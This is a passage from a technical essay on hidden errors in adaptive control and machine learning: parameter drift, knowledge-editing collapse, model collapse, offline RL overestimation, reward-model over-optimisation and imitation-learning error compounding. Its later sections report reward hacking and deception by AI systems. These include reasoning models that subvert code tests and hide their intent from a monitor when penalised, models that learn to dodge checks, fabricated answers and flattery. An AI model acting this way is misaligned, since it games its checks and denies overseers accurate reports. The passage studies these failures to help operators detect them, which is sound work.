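Checking the formal definition of persistent excitation would not have revealed the problem here. A constant nonzero output is enough to excite a model with one parameter, so Åström's controller meets the condition for the model it has, although it would not for the model it should have had. An engineer who checks excitation therefore also needs to consider what the model leaves out.

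### How long the quiet period can last

*On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems* (Espana and Praly, 1993) analyses almost the same system and finds that its behaviour depends on the ratio of the target to the disturbance. In Åström's example, this ratio, y₀/a, falls from 1.11 to 0.56 when the target changes.

- Above 1, they expect the system to settle at its target from any starting point. They proved this only for starting points nearby.
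- Between 0 and 1, bursts can occur. They conjecture that the bursts fade into a steady alternation between two values, which in the example would be about 1.36 and 0.04.
- Between −1 and 0, where target and disturbance have opposite signs, bursts or other oscillations can continue indefinitely, and from some starting points the parameter grows without limit.

When the disturbance is small, the drift between bursts is slow. Its speed is roughly proportional to the square of the disturbance, so if the target and the disturbance both shrink tenfold, the quiet period becomes about a hundred times longer. A long record of good performance is therefore weak evidence that such a controller is safe. Espana and Praly add that a regulator normally works with the target and the disturbance both close to zero, where a tiny change in either can move it from one kind of behaviour to another.

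Åström also describes bursts caused by noise alone. Sensor noise enters the parameters through the update rule, so the strength of the feedback fluctuates. In the simplest version, a quantity x returns towards zero at an average rate of 1, with random noise both in that rate and in x itself. The average of x always decays to zero, but the variance of x grows without limit if the noise in the rate has a variance above 2. This growth comes from rare, very large excursions, which tracking only the average would not reveal.

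### What no standard estimator can avoid

A better update rule cannot remove the problem entirely. Tsakalis (1997) proved in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* a lower limit on the worst-case error of a broad class of estimators for linear models. The class includes any estimator that uses only past data, changes at a finite speed, keeps its parameters within an allowed range and finds the right answer when the data are clean and varied.

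The proof constructs a case in which all of them fail. Suppose the output is the true slope, 1, times the input, plus a disturbance of at most 0.02. While the inputs vary between −0.01 and 0.01, a disturbance equal to twice the input makes the data identical to undisturbed data with a slope of 3. An estimator that would find the right slope from undisturbed data must therefore settle on 3, and its prediction error is then zero. If the input jumps to 10, the estimator predicts 30, but the real output is 10.

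A smaller disturbance does not make the burst smaller. With a limit of 0.002, the same thing happens if the early inputs stay below 0.001. In general, the worst error that keeps coming back is:

largest input × largest parameter error the allowed range permits + largest disturbance

A second result covers a process that slowly changes. While the input is zero, the true slope can move from one end of the allowed range to the other without affecting the measurements. Tsakalis calls the estimator "blind" to this movement, which shows up as a burst when the input returns. The error grew because the process changed while the model's parameters stayed the same, and no rule for processing the recorded data could have prevented it.

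The theorems prove that such worst-case inputs and disturbances exist, but they don't establish how often a real system would encounter them.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Added excitation | Varies the inputs on purpose | Disturbs the output |
| Leakage | Pulls the parameters slightly towards a default at each update | Biases the parameters even when the data are good |
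| Dead zone | Ignores prediction errors below a threshold | Lets those errors persist |
| Bounds on the parameters | Keeps them within a chosen range | Requires knowing a safe range in advance |
| Freezing updates | Stops learning once performance is good | Keeps whatever parameters the controller has, right or wrong |

Of these remedies, only added excitation supplies new information. But as the control theorist Feldbaum described in 1960, a controller has to probe enough to learn without probing so much that it controls badly. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that machine learning has the same problem, known there as the tradeoff between exploration and exploitation.

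The other remedies limit the damage from missing information, but leakage does not do so reliably. Cao and colleagues note that bursts can occur with or without it when excitation is lacking. A dead zone works only if its threshold is high enough. In Åström's example with a target of 0.5, the output would settle at 0.7, an error of 0.2, if the estimate stayed at 2.5, so a threshold below 0.2 cannot stop the estimate from reaching the unstable range. Espana and Praly's result requires a threshold of |a| + |y₀|, or 1.4, to guarantee that the estimate stays out of that range from every starting point. That threshold is almost three times the target.

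Bounds would prevent the bursts in the example if the engineer knew to keep θ̂ at or below 2.4, but the output would then settle at 0.74, a permanent error of 0.24.

Tsakalis compared some of these options in a simulation that alternated between 85 time units with a weak command signal and 15 with a strong one. With fixed bounds that included unstable values, the parameters drifted towards instability in every weak phase, and the output burst at the start of every strong one. The bursts did not die out over repeated cycles. A dead zone reduced them considerably but let the error reach almost 2 during the strong phases. The best result came from narrowing the bounds as the data ruled out parameter values. This method needs a reliable limit on the disturbance, and Tsakalis expects it to fail if the process changes.

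In *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026) tested freezing a controller's updates on a physical beam. A shaker vibrated the half-metre aluminium beam 20 times a second, and the adaptive controller used a second shaker to cancel the movement. Once the beam was almost still, the measurements were almost all noise. When the controller kept updating, its parameters drifted and the vibration came back. In the other runs, it stopped updating whenever a running average of the tip's movement fell below 0.05 mm, and the beam stayed almost still.

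The experiment used a single vibration frequency, and the researchers have not proved that the parameters stay bounded in general. Freezing also depends on the measured error. In Åström's controller at a target of 1, it would have frozen the wrong estimate of 2.4. That would still have been an improvement, because after the later change of target the controller would have missed by a steady 0.24 instead of producing a burst.

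### Repeated edits to a language model

A similar pattern appears in language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Retraining a model to correct one fact is expensive, so researchers have developed knowledge editing, which directly changes some of the model's weights, the internal numbers set by training. They judge an edit by whether the model now prefers the new answer and whether its answers about similar subjects stay the same. An operator who corrects facts one at a time would naturally check the new answer but could easily miss damage to the others.

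Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied up to 1,000 successive edits to one model using the ROME editing method. The edits inserted false facts, so the model could not have learned the answers beforehand. At first almost every new edit succeeded, but the model's answers about neighbouring subjects got steadily worse, it began to forget earlier edits, and its scores on general language tasks declined. Then, after between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single "disabling edit" made the model forget nearly all its earlier edits and left it unable to do the general tasks. New edits also began to fail. Disabling edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones.

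The gradual damage and the sudden collapse had different causes. In a follow-up, *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli traced the disabling edits to an inconsistency in how the ROME software computed its updates. Correcting it stopped the sudden collapses. The collapses in the original result are therefore poor evidence that small errors build up to a breaking point.

But other editing methods also fail. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, used a method called MEMIT to apply 2,000 edits in 20 rounds. The model's performance was stable in the early rounds, deteriorated rapidly after round 10 and had almost entirely collapsed by round 20. They linked the collapse to the directions in which a layer's weights act most strongly. Repeated editing gradually rotated these directions, and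 random changes to them did far more harm than equally large changes elsewhere. An overall measure used to track this damage fell sharply only after about round 15, when performance was already declining, so it would have been a poor early warning.

#### A proof of safety and its limits

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent side effects altogether. The method treats a layer as a matrix W that turns an input pattern, or key, into an output, and an edit adds a change Δ to W. If K₀ contains the keys of all the facts to protect, the edit leaves those facts alone whenever ΔK₀ = 0. AlphaEdit projects every edit onto the set of changes that meet this condition, called the null space. Each edit then leaves the protected facts unchanged, and so does the sum of any number of edits.

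For example, suppose a layer computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and every protected fact has x₂ = 0. Changing w₂ then has no effect on the outputs for those facts. But if one protected fact has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.01, raising w₂ by 1 shifts its output by 0.01, and a thousand such edits shift it by 10. If each edit instead raised or lowered w₂ by 1 at random, the shifts would partly cancel, and the typical total would be about 0.3.

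AlphaEdit's null space is approximate in this way. Nobody has a list of everything a language model knows, so Fang and colleagues estimated K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. They also treated directions that the protected keys hardly use as unused. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that a finite sample can give only an approximate projection. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured the resulting leakage and found that it grew as edits accumulated, often exceeding the leakage from MEMIT, which has no such guarantee.

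AlphaEdit was still a large improvement in practice. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3, a language model from Meta, 98.9% of its edits worked, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed these results in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows how often two models preferred the new answer and how often they still got neighbouring facts right.

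| Edits so far | Llama 3: new answer | Llama 3: neighbouring facts | GPT-J: new answer | GPT-J: neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 89.5% | 15.7% | 83.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 51.4% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 97.8% | 62.2% |

At 2,000 edits, the system would have looked nearly perfect to someone who checked only the edited facts, but Llama 3 had already lost 20 percentage points on neighbouring facts. By 5,000 edits, both models were close to a coin toss on both edited and neighbouring facts. GPT-J's recovery is still unexplained, and Suresh and Hariharan suggest it may be a fault in the evaluation.

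They also tested abilities that the edits were not meant to change. Llama 3's score on a reading test fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1 over the 10,000 edits, with a sharp drop after about 5,000. Its score on a test of refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones dropped sharply at about the same point. Even at 2,000 edits, the models often wrote incoherent text, although their scores for edited facts were excellent. The researchers could not determine whether editing or a software bug caused this.

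Newer methods let a model tolerate more edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports good answers after 20,000 edits, whereas a model edited with AlphaEdit had begun to repeat a fragment of a word by 8,000. Zhang and colleagues also tested their remedy, which keeps edits away from a layer's strongest directions, up to 20,000 edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) found that most existing methods still struggled at 6,000 edits made one at a time. A safe number of edits therefore applies only to the method and model tested. AlphaEdit failed on two of the newer models that Suresh and Hariharan tried, probably because their internal structure breaks its assumptions.

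### Training on a model's own outputs

Updates can also damage a model when its own outputs become its training data. This happens if a company trains a new model on text that an older one wrote, or on web text that includes a lot of such writing. Rare cases tend to disappear first, because a limited sample of the older model's output often misses them.

Suppose a category makes up 0.001 of the real data and a developer draws a random sample of 1,000 examples. The chance that the sample contains no examples of the category is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it contains none, a model that reproduces the sample's frequencies will never generate the category, and a successor trained only on that model's outputs cannot learn it. If each generation trains on 1,000 outputs from the one before, the chance that the category has vanished rises to about 53% after two generations, 73% after five and 84%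 after ten. A category that makes up a tenth of the data is almost certain to survive all ten generations.

Broad measurements, such as the total share of rare cases, may not reveal the loss. If 100 such rare categories together make up 10% of the data, only about 16 of them are left after ten generations. Their combined share is still 10% on average, because the remaining categories have become more common.

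In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed that real models degrade in this way. They repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model, each time on text generated by the previous version. Later versions produced too much text to which the original model assigned high probability, and they also made strange errors that the original would almost never have made. The researchers call the loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late collapse, the outputs vary little and barely resemble the original data. When 10% of the original data was kept in each round, the models degraded only slightly.

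Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the damage depends on discarding old data. When they added each generation's outputs to the original data and all earlier outputs, language models and image generators did not collapse. They also proved that in linear regression, the expected error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replace the last, but never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error if the data accumulate.

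The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter standard, by which a model has collapsed if adding more data no longer improves it. In the simplified models they analysed, this could happen with as little as 1% synthetic data. The two results are compatible, because an error can stop growing without shrinking to zero.

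The reply supports a simple precaution for operators, keeping the original data and including them in every round of training. Every category in the original sample then stays in the training set. This does not help with the 37% of rare categories that the original sample missed, and old data can become misleading if the world has changed since.

### Where the control theory applies and where it is only a comparison

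For models that are linear in their parameters, drift and bursting can be proved mathematically. Tsakalis's limits hold for every estimator that meets the stated conditions, regardless of its application. The stability limit in Åström's example follows from a few lines of algebra. AlphaEdit's guarantee is also a theorem about a linear layer, and its leakage comes from the gap between the estimated null space and the real one.

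No comparable theorem covers a whole neural network. Each layer changes the next layer's input, so an update can alter the answer to an input that seems unrelated to the feedback. No theorem shows that a language model must deteriorate slowly and then collapse, or how many edits that would take. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare the modified update rules of adaptive control to regularisation in machine learning, which penalises large or complicated solutions during training. The comparison suggests remedies, but it does not extend the guarantees of adaptive control to neural networks.

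The mechanisms also differ in whether failures produce data that corrects them. In adaptive control, the controller's actions produce the data for its next update, so a burst supplies the missing information and the parameters recover. In the editing experiments, earlier edits affect how the software computes later ones, but researchers chose the facts in advance, so the model's failures do not generate corrections. Most of the edited models stayed damaged. Training a model on its own outputs does form a loop, but the model cannot recover a category it has lost because it cannot generate examples of it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) studied another loop, in which a model writes its own training material for each new text it reads. Performance on earlier texts declined gradually as these updates accumulated.

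### Measuring what an update changed

An operator can measure how much an update changed the model's answers in the unobserved region without knowing any of the right answers. The operator runs the old and new versions on the same sample of cases from that region and counts how often they disagree. If each case has one right answer, the error rates of the two versions cannot differ by more than the disagreement rate. If two versions of the invoice model from the opening example disagree on 2% of Portuguese invoices, the update raised the hidden error rate on those invoices by at most 2 percentage points.

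The same count gives a minimum for the errors. Whenever the versions disagree, at least one is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the disagreement rate. If they disagree on 30% of invoices, at least one version is wrong on 15% or more.

The comparison should include a copy of the model from the day it was first approved. Twenty updates that each change 1% of the answers look harmless one at a time, but together they could change up to 20%. The operator should also count the updates and compare that number with the longest sequence of updates anyone has tested on that model and method. If the training data include the model's own outputs, counting the examples in each known rare category will show which categories are disappearing.

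For a linear model, the operator can also check the excitation directly by averaging φφᵀ over recent data and finding the smallest eigenvalue of the result. A value of zero means that the data contain no information about some combination of parameters. In Åström's example, with a included in the model, the smallest eigenvalue is 0 if the output always equals 1. It rises to 0.04 if the output spends half its time at 0.5, and to 1 if it spends half its time at −1.

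Comparing versions reveals only changes in the model. If the Portuguese suppliers adopt a new layout and the model doesn't change, the old and new versions will agree on every invoice even if the hidden error doubles. Detecting the increase requires new cases with known answers.

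## Checking whether optimisation steers the system towards hidden errors

Even if a model doesn't change, its errors can do more harm when some process searches for the options it rates highest. A shop shows the advert with the highest predicted sales, a robot takes the action with the highest predicted value, and developers train a chatbot to write answers that a scoring model rates highly. Each relies on a learned estimate, a trained model that stands in for the true value, reward or quality. The search finds options that the estimate overrates as well as good ones, so an estimate that is accurate on average can be badly wrong about the options the search picks.

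### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose a shop can show one of four adverts, and each truly earns 10 a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The shop has tried adverts A, B and C for 100 days each and advert D for only 4. The average of n days has a typical error of 10/√n, which is 1 for the first three adverts and 5 for D.

The shop picks the advert with the highest recorded average. If the four averages were equally reliable, it would pick D 25% of the time, but here it picks D about 43% of the time. D's average is about 4.5 too high when the shop picks it, compared with about 0.9 for the other adverts when they are picked. D is just as likely to have the lowest average, but then the shop doesn't use it, so D's underestimates don't affect what the shop expects to earn.

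A longer list of options makes the problem worse. If every estimate has a typical error of 1, the best-looking of 10 equally good options is overrated by 1.5 on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 by 3.2.

If the shop keeps showing D, new sales figures will correct the overestimate. An advert that the shop underrates gets no new figures, so that error can last. If no new data arrive at all, the shop corrects neither error.

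### Learning from a fixed log

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that bring the most reward over time. In offline reinforcement learning, the system learns from a fixed log of past decisions and cannot try anything new. This is useful where experiments are slow, expensive or dangerous.

Many of these methods learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and choosing well afterwards. Each record in the log contains a situation, an action, the reward r and the next situation s′. Training moves Q(s, a) towards a target, in a step known as the Bellman update:

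target for Q(s, a) = r + γ × the maximum of Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The maximum covers every action the system could take in s′, including those nobody has taken there. For those actions, Q is extrapolated from other cases, and the maximum picks out the extrapolations that are too high.

The update also carries the error back to earlier situations. Suppose the last decision in a task has two possible actions. One appears in the log many times and brings a reward of 1. The other never appears and would bring 0, but the model estimates it at 3. With γ = 0.99 and no other rewards, the situation one step earlier gets a value of 2.97 when the right value is 0.99. Ten steps earlier, the estimate is still 2.7. The actions that lead towards the mistake are therefore overvalued too, and they may be common in the log, so counting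 how often each action appears would not show that their values are wrong.

If every target is too high by the same amount ε, the errors add up along the way:

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 the total is 100ε. Ordinary noise is enough to produce such a bias. With five equally good actions in each situation and a typical error of 0.1 in each estimate, the maximum is too high by about 0.12 on average, and the values end up too high by about 11.5. The harm comes from actions that the model overrates more than their alternatives, since a bias that was the same for all actions would not change which one ranks highest. These overrated actions tend to be the ones with the least data.

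*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) gave the first clear demonstration. In one experiment with a simulated one-legged robot, two learners trained at the same time using the same standard algorithm and identical data, but only one controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable while those of the controlling learner stayed steady. Since the algorithm and data were the same, the gap arose because only the controlling learner's choices were ever tried out.

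In another experiment, the log held a million steps by an expert. The learner soon chose actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates rose sharply, and it failed to learn the task. A large log with deliberately varied actions did not solve the problem either.

Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that the simplest version of the method, in which Q is a table with one entry for each situation and action, learns the best strategy for an altered world. In that world, any untried action ends the task at once and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table. More training on the same log never changes that value. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar failure on Atari video games, where standard algorithms did worse than the player that had produced the log.

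### Pessimism and what it costs

The usual remedy is to discourage the system from choosing options for which it has little data. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a second model to propose only actions that resemble those in the log, and let the system choose the best of these. *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026) lists other approaches, such as penalising departures from the logged behaviour, lowering the value estimates, and detecting unfamiliar situations and actions.

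The shop could be pessimistic and subtract twice the typical error from each average before comparing them. It would then choose D about 4% of the time instead of 43%. But suppose D is the best advert and earns 15 a day. Picking the highest average would choose D 79% of the time, while the pessimistic rule would choose it only 22% of the time. If the shop never shows D, the estimate for D stays uncertain and the rule keeps rejecting it. Pessimism makes the shop less likely to choose overrated options, but it also rejects some good ones and does not shrink the unobserved region.

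Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, with their restriction, the system does at least as well as whoever produced the log when it starts from any situation in the log. The proof assumes that the number of situations is finite and that actions have no random effects. It does not cover neural networks in noisy environments.

### The drop when online training begins

Developers often train a system offline and then let it continue learning in the real environment. This supplies the missing feedback, but performance often gets worse before it improves. In one test in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), a one-legged robot's performance fell drastically when online training began, then recovered, and after a million steps was better than at the start. Anyone who stopped the test before the recovery would have concluded that online training was harmful.

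Researchers disagree about the cause. *Moment Matching Q-Learning* attributes the drop to distribution shift, while *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces failures to diverging value estimates. *OGPO* (2026) found values that were too low as well as too high, so overestimation is only part of the explanation.

In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) took robot arms that had learned to imitate experts on six simulated tasks and trained them further online. Some started with a Q function learned from logged data and others with a randomly initialised one. The learned function gave little or no lasting benefit, and on several tasks it made learning worse.

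This was true even when the starting behaviour succeeded almost every time, because a Q function learned from the log estimates how well things will go if the robot carries on as before. But online training needs the values for the better behaviour it is moving towards. Searching the log for higher-valued actions did not close the gap, though better coverage helped. When Dong and colleagues trained several different policies on the same data and let each of them act in the environment first, final results improved by 26% on average over the ordinary learned function. An operator should therefore start online training where failures do little harm, even if the offline values look accurate for the current behaviour.

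### Reward models

Chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to write answers with high predicted scores. Beyond some point, the score can keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

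Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without the cost of repeatedly asking people, by using a large "gold" reward model in their place. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels. They then optimised answers for a small model's score and used the gold model to measure how "true" quality changed.

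They tried reinforcement learning and also a simpler method, best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality followed these curves:

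best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the first curve to data up to n = 1,000 and checked that it held up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the second curve also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model.

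Random noise in the scores cannot by itself explain the fall. If each score equals true quality plus independent noise that averages zero, and both follow a bell curve, Gao and colleagues show that:

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V/(V + N)

If true quality and the noise in the score have equal variance, half of any gain in score is a gain in true quality. Quality would then rise more slowly than the score but would never fall. If quality does fall, the errors behave differently among the highest-scoring answers than among the rest.

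#### Optimisation raises exposure

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why errors among the highest-scoring answers matter so much. Developers usually add a penalty of strength β (unrelated to the β in the curves above) for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, training then multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the original model's answers have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of the trained model's answers that comes from the top tenth of scores changes with β as follows.

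| Penalty strength β | Share of answers from the original top tenth |
|---|---|
| No optimisation | 10% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 63% |
| 0.05 | 86% |

If people labelled few answers of this kind, optimisation raises exposure from 10% to 63% or more without changing the reward model. The reward model's accuracy on the original test answers also stays the same, so measuring it doesn't reveal the increase.

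In theory, a reward model that ranks only the best tenth of answers correctly can lead to nearly the best possible result, even if it misjudges the rest, so effort may be best spent on ranking those top answers. Such answers are rare, so *Chasing the Tail* used answers from stronger models to write more discriminating marking criteria. On medical questions, a chatbot trained with the improved criteria beat a reference model 34.4% of the time, compared with 21.7% for one trained with the initial criteria.

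The benefit of collecting more human comparisons grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats the problem as picking the best of many random values from noisy comparisons. It concludes that the KL divergence a developer can usefully allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the achievable gain with the square root of that logarithm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would therefore roughly double the useful KL divergence and raise the gain by about 40%. The paper's experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fit this well. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for the exact formula.

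### When quality levels off and when it falls

Over-optimisation can raise a model's score without making its average answer worse. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models against reward models from both families and used two larger reward models to estimate true quality. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in score had no matching gain in quality, but quality levelled off instead of collapsing. They attribute this to the penalty on moving away from the original model. When they loosened the penalty in one exploratory run, quality declined slightly after its peak.

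The average stayed steady even though particular kinds of answer changed a lot. Wang and colleagues asked each model ordinary factual questions and questions about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist.

| Model | Invented details about things that do not exist | Left ordinary questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained on the Qwen reward model | 97% | 10% |
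| Qwen, trained on the Llama reward model | 17% | 67% |
| Llama before training | 95% | 21% |
| Llama, trained on the Qwen reward model | 100% | 10% |
| Llama, trained on the Llama reward model | 30% | 98% |

Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen reward model scored confidently made-up answers higher than answers that honestly admitted uncertainty, and models trained on it made things up more often. Models trained on the Llama reward model learned to explain how to look up the answer instead of giving it. The training prompts rarely included questions of these kinds, so an average over similar prompts would hardly reflect either change.

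Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models adopted a wrong answer that the user had suggested. The reward models scored such answers about the same as others, and the models' tendency to adopt them hardly changed during training. Optimisation increased the hidden errors that raised the score, but not this one, which had little effect on the score.

Quality can fall if the score rewards something easier than being right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search assistant that earned separate points for searching, citing sources, using the right format and answering correctly. It learned to collect the easy points, and its share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9% even though its training score had risen. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to favour apologies,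 and the chatbot apologised more and more until training collapsed.

Developers can collect new human judgements on the chatbot's latest answers and retrain the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows over-optimisation but that each round helps less than the one before. Developers can also take a pessimistic approach. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a standard version, in which they judge a chatbot by the worst plausible reward model close to the learned one.

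### Does training on approval hide the remaining problems?

The reward models in these experiments were imperfect copies of a judge that the researchers treated as correct. Human judges make mistakes too, and a perfect copy of their preferences would include those mistakes. For example, people may approve of flattery, as happened with a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth builds a broader argument on this in the essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. Engineers normally make things safe by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. Some developers fix faults, but removing the messages is easier, so the software begins to fail silently. Wentworth argues that RLHF has the same structure. It removes problems that people see and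 leaves those they overlook, so engineers lose the information they need for the next fix. On this argument, selection for approval is enough to hide problems, even if the AI is neither clever nor deceitful.

One can object that Wentworth treats iteration as either working or failing, when it can also work slowly or for only some errors. Paul Christiano calculates in *Handling adversarial errors* that if a system gets feedback on a random 1% of its decisions, it makes about 99 bad decisions of a given kind before one that somebody corrects. The system then learns a hundred times more slowly than with full feedback, but it still learns. The objection is weaker for errors that people cannot recognise even when they check, since more checking by the same people won't correct them. The disagreement therefore depends on how many serious errors are of that kind and whether developers can find them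 another way.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) examines models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When these models cheat, for instance by subverting the tests for a piece of code, they often state the plan in their reasoning, where a second model can spot it. When OpenAI penalised such statements during training, most of the cheating continued and the models learned to hide their intent. Someone who read only the reasoning could have mistaken this for an improvement.

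This result supports Wentworth's mechanism, since penalising the visible sign of a problem hid more of the problem. It also supports the objection, since iteration got harder but did not stop. OpenAI could still learn that the penalty had not ended the cheating, though only because it had evidence besides the reasoning. The experiment is only indirect evidence about RLHF in general, because the penalty applied to written reasoning instead of to answers that people had judged.

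OpenAI recommends against putting strong optimisation pressure directly on the written reasoning of the most advanced models. In its safety report for the 2026 model Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. Mowshowitz suspects that indirect pressure may still be making the reasoning less informative.

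### Checks during optimisation

The most direct check is to compare the learned score with fresh human judgements or real outcomes at regular points during optimisation. The fresh cases must come from the system's current outputs, because the old test set contains few of the options that the search now favours. Wang and colleagues summarise the comparison in a single number, the capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gain in true quality / gain in score)

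Both gains must be measured on a common scale, such as standard deviations among the original model's answers. If the score has risen by 1 and human ratings by 0.4, the index is 0.6, so 60% of the apparent gain is not real. An index above 1 means quality has fallen. Wang and colleagues calculate the index only once the score has risen by at least 0.25, because the ratio is unreliable for small gains.

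An operator should also calculate the index for the most recent stretch of training, because genuine early progress can keep the index for the whole run low. In one of the runs, this overall index was only 0.39 at the end, even though quality had stopped improving at step 370 of 600 and almost none of the later gain in score was real.

Distance from the data is easier to measure because it needs no new judgements. For a chatbot, the operator can track the KL divergence from the original model. For a system trained on a log, the operator can count how often it now picks actions that the log rarely or never contains in similar situations. A large distance means that old test results are no longer a good guide to the current system, but the system may be unsafe even when the distance is small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a model trained on legal questions. Between training steps 15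 and 45, the model's score rose while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, at a KL divergence of only about 0.007.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a KL divergence above 15 as a warning sign, but such a rule would have missed this failure. Thresholds like this are also hard to transfer between setups, because some software reports the divergence per token (a word or part of one) and some reports it for the whole answer. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit set for one method does not suit the other.

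As quick checks, the guide also recommends watching for answers that keep getting longer or more repetitive, and reading the 20 highest-scoring answers to see what they have in common. These answers are the most likely to be overrated, so reading them can reveal a pattern such as constant apologies, but measuring how common the pattern is takes a random sample. Developers can also search for answers that score higher than they deserve. If the score is rising but the system no longer wins more comparisons against its original version, the guide advises going back to the last version that was still improving, then strengthening the penalty.

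For a system that learns values, the equivalent check is to let it act in a safe setting and compare the predicted rewards with those it receives. *OGPO* did this with 32 trial runs at several stages of training. Arithmetic alone can expose some impossible values. For example, if no single reward can exceed 1 and γ is 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, so any higher estimate is wrong.

Checks lose their value if the system can learn to pass them. Wang and colleagues used the results of some of their checks in training, replacing the learned score with the true one and subtracting a penalty if the learned score had been too high. Random checks worked as well as checks targeted at suspicious answers. With targeted checks, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for triggering a check, a first sign that the models were learning to avoid them.

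The operator's own choices can have the same effect as the search. Suppose a developer saves ten versions of a chatbot during training, scores each with a typical error of 2 percentage points, and releases the one with the highest score. If all ten are equally good, the chosen version's score will be about 3 points too high on average. The developer can get an unbiased estimate by testing that version again on cases that weren't used to choose it.

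## Checking whether one mistake leads the system into unfamiliar situations

A system that acts in many steps can cause its own distribution shift. Each action affects what the system encounters next, so one mistake can lead it into situations its training data never covered, where it is likely to make more mistakes. A test on familiar situations measures how often the first mistake happens, but not what follows.

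The problem is clearest in imitation learning, where a model learns to copy an expert. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains the model on recordings of situations and the action the expert took in each. A self-driving car could learn this way from human driving. But a good driver rarely drifts towards the verge, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back. If the model steers slightly wrong and the car nears the verge, it has little to copy. Test recordings from the same driver also contain few of these situations, so the model's measured accuracy stays high.

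### How the cost grows with the length of a run

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the total penalty for such mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a run has T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the expert's penalty is zero. Also suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε in situations the expert would meet.

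1. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε.
2. In the worst case the learner never recovers, and every step from t onwards costs 1. That is T − t + 1 steps.
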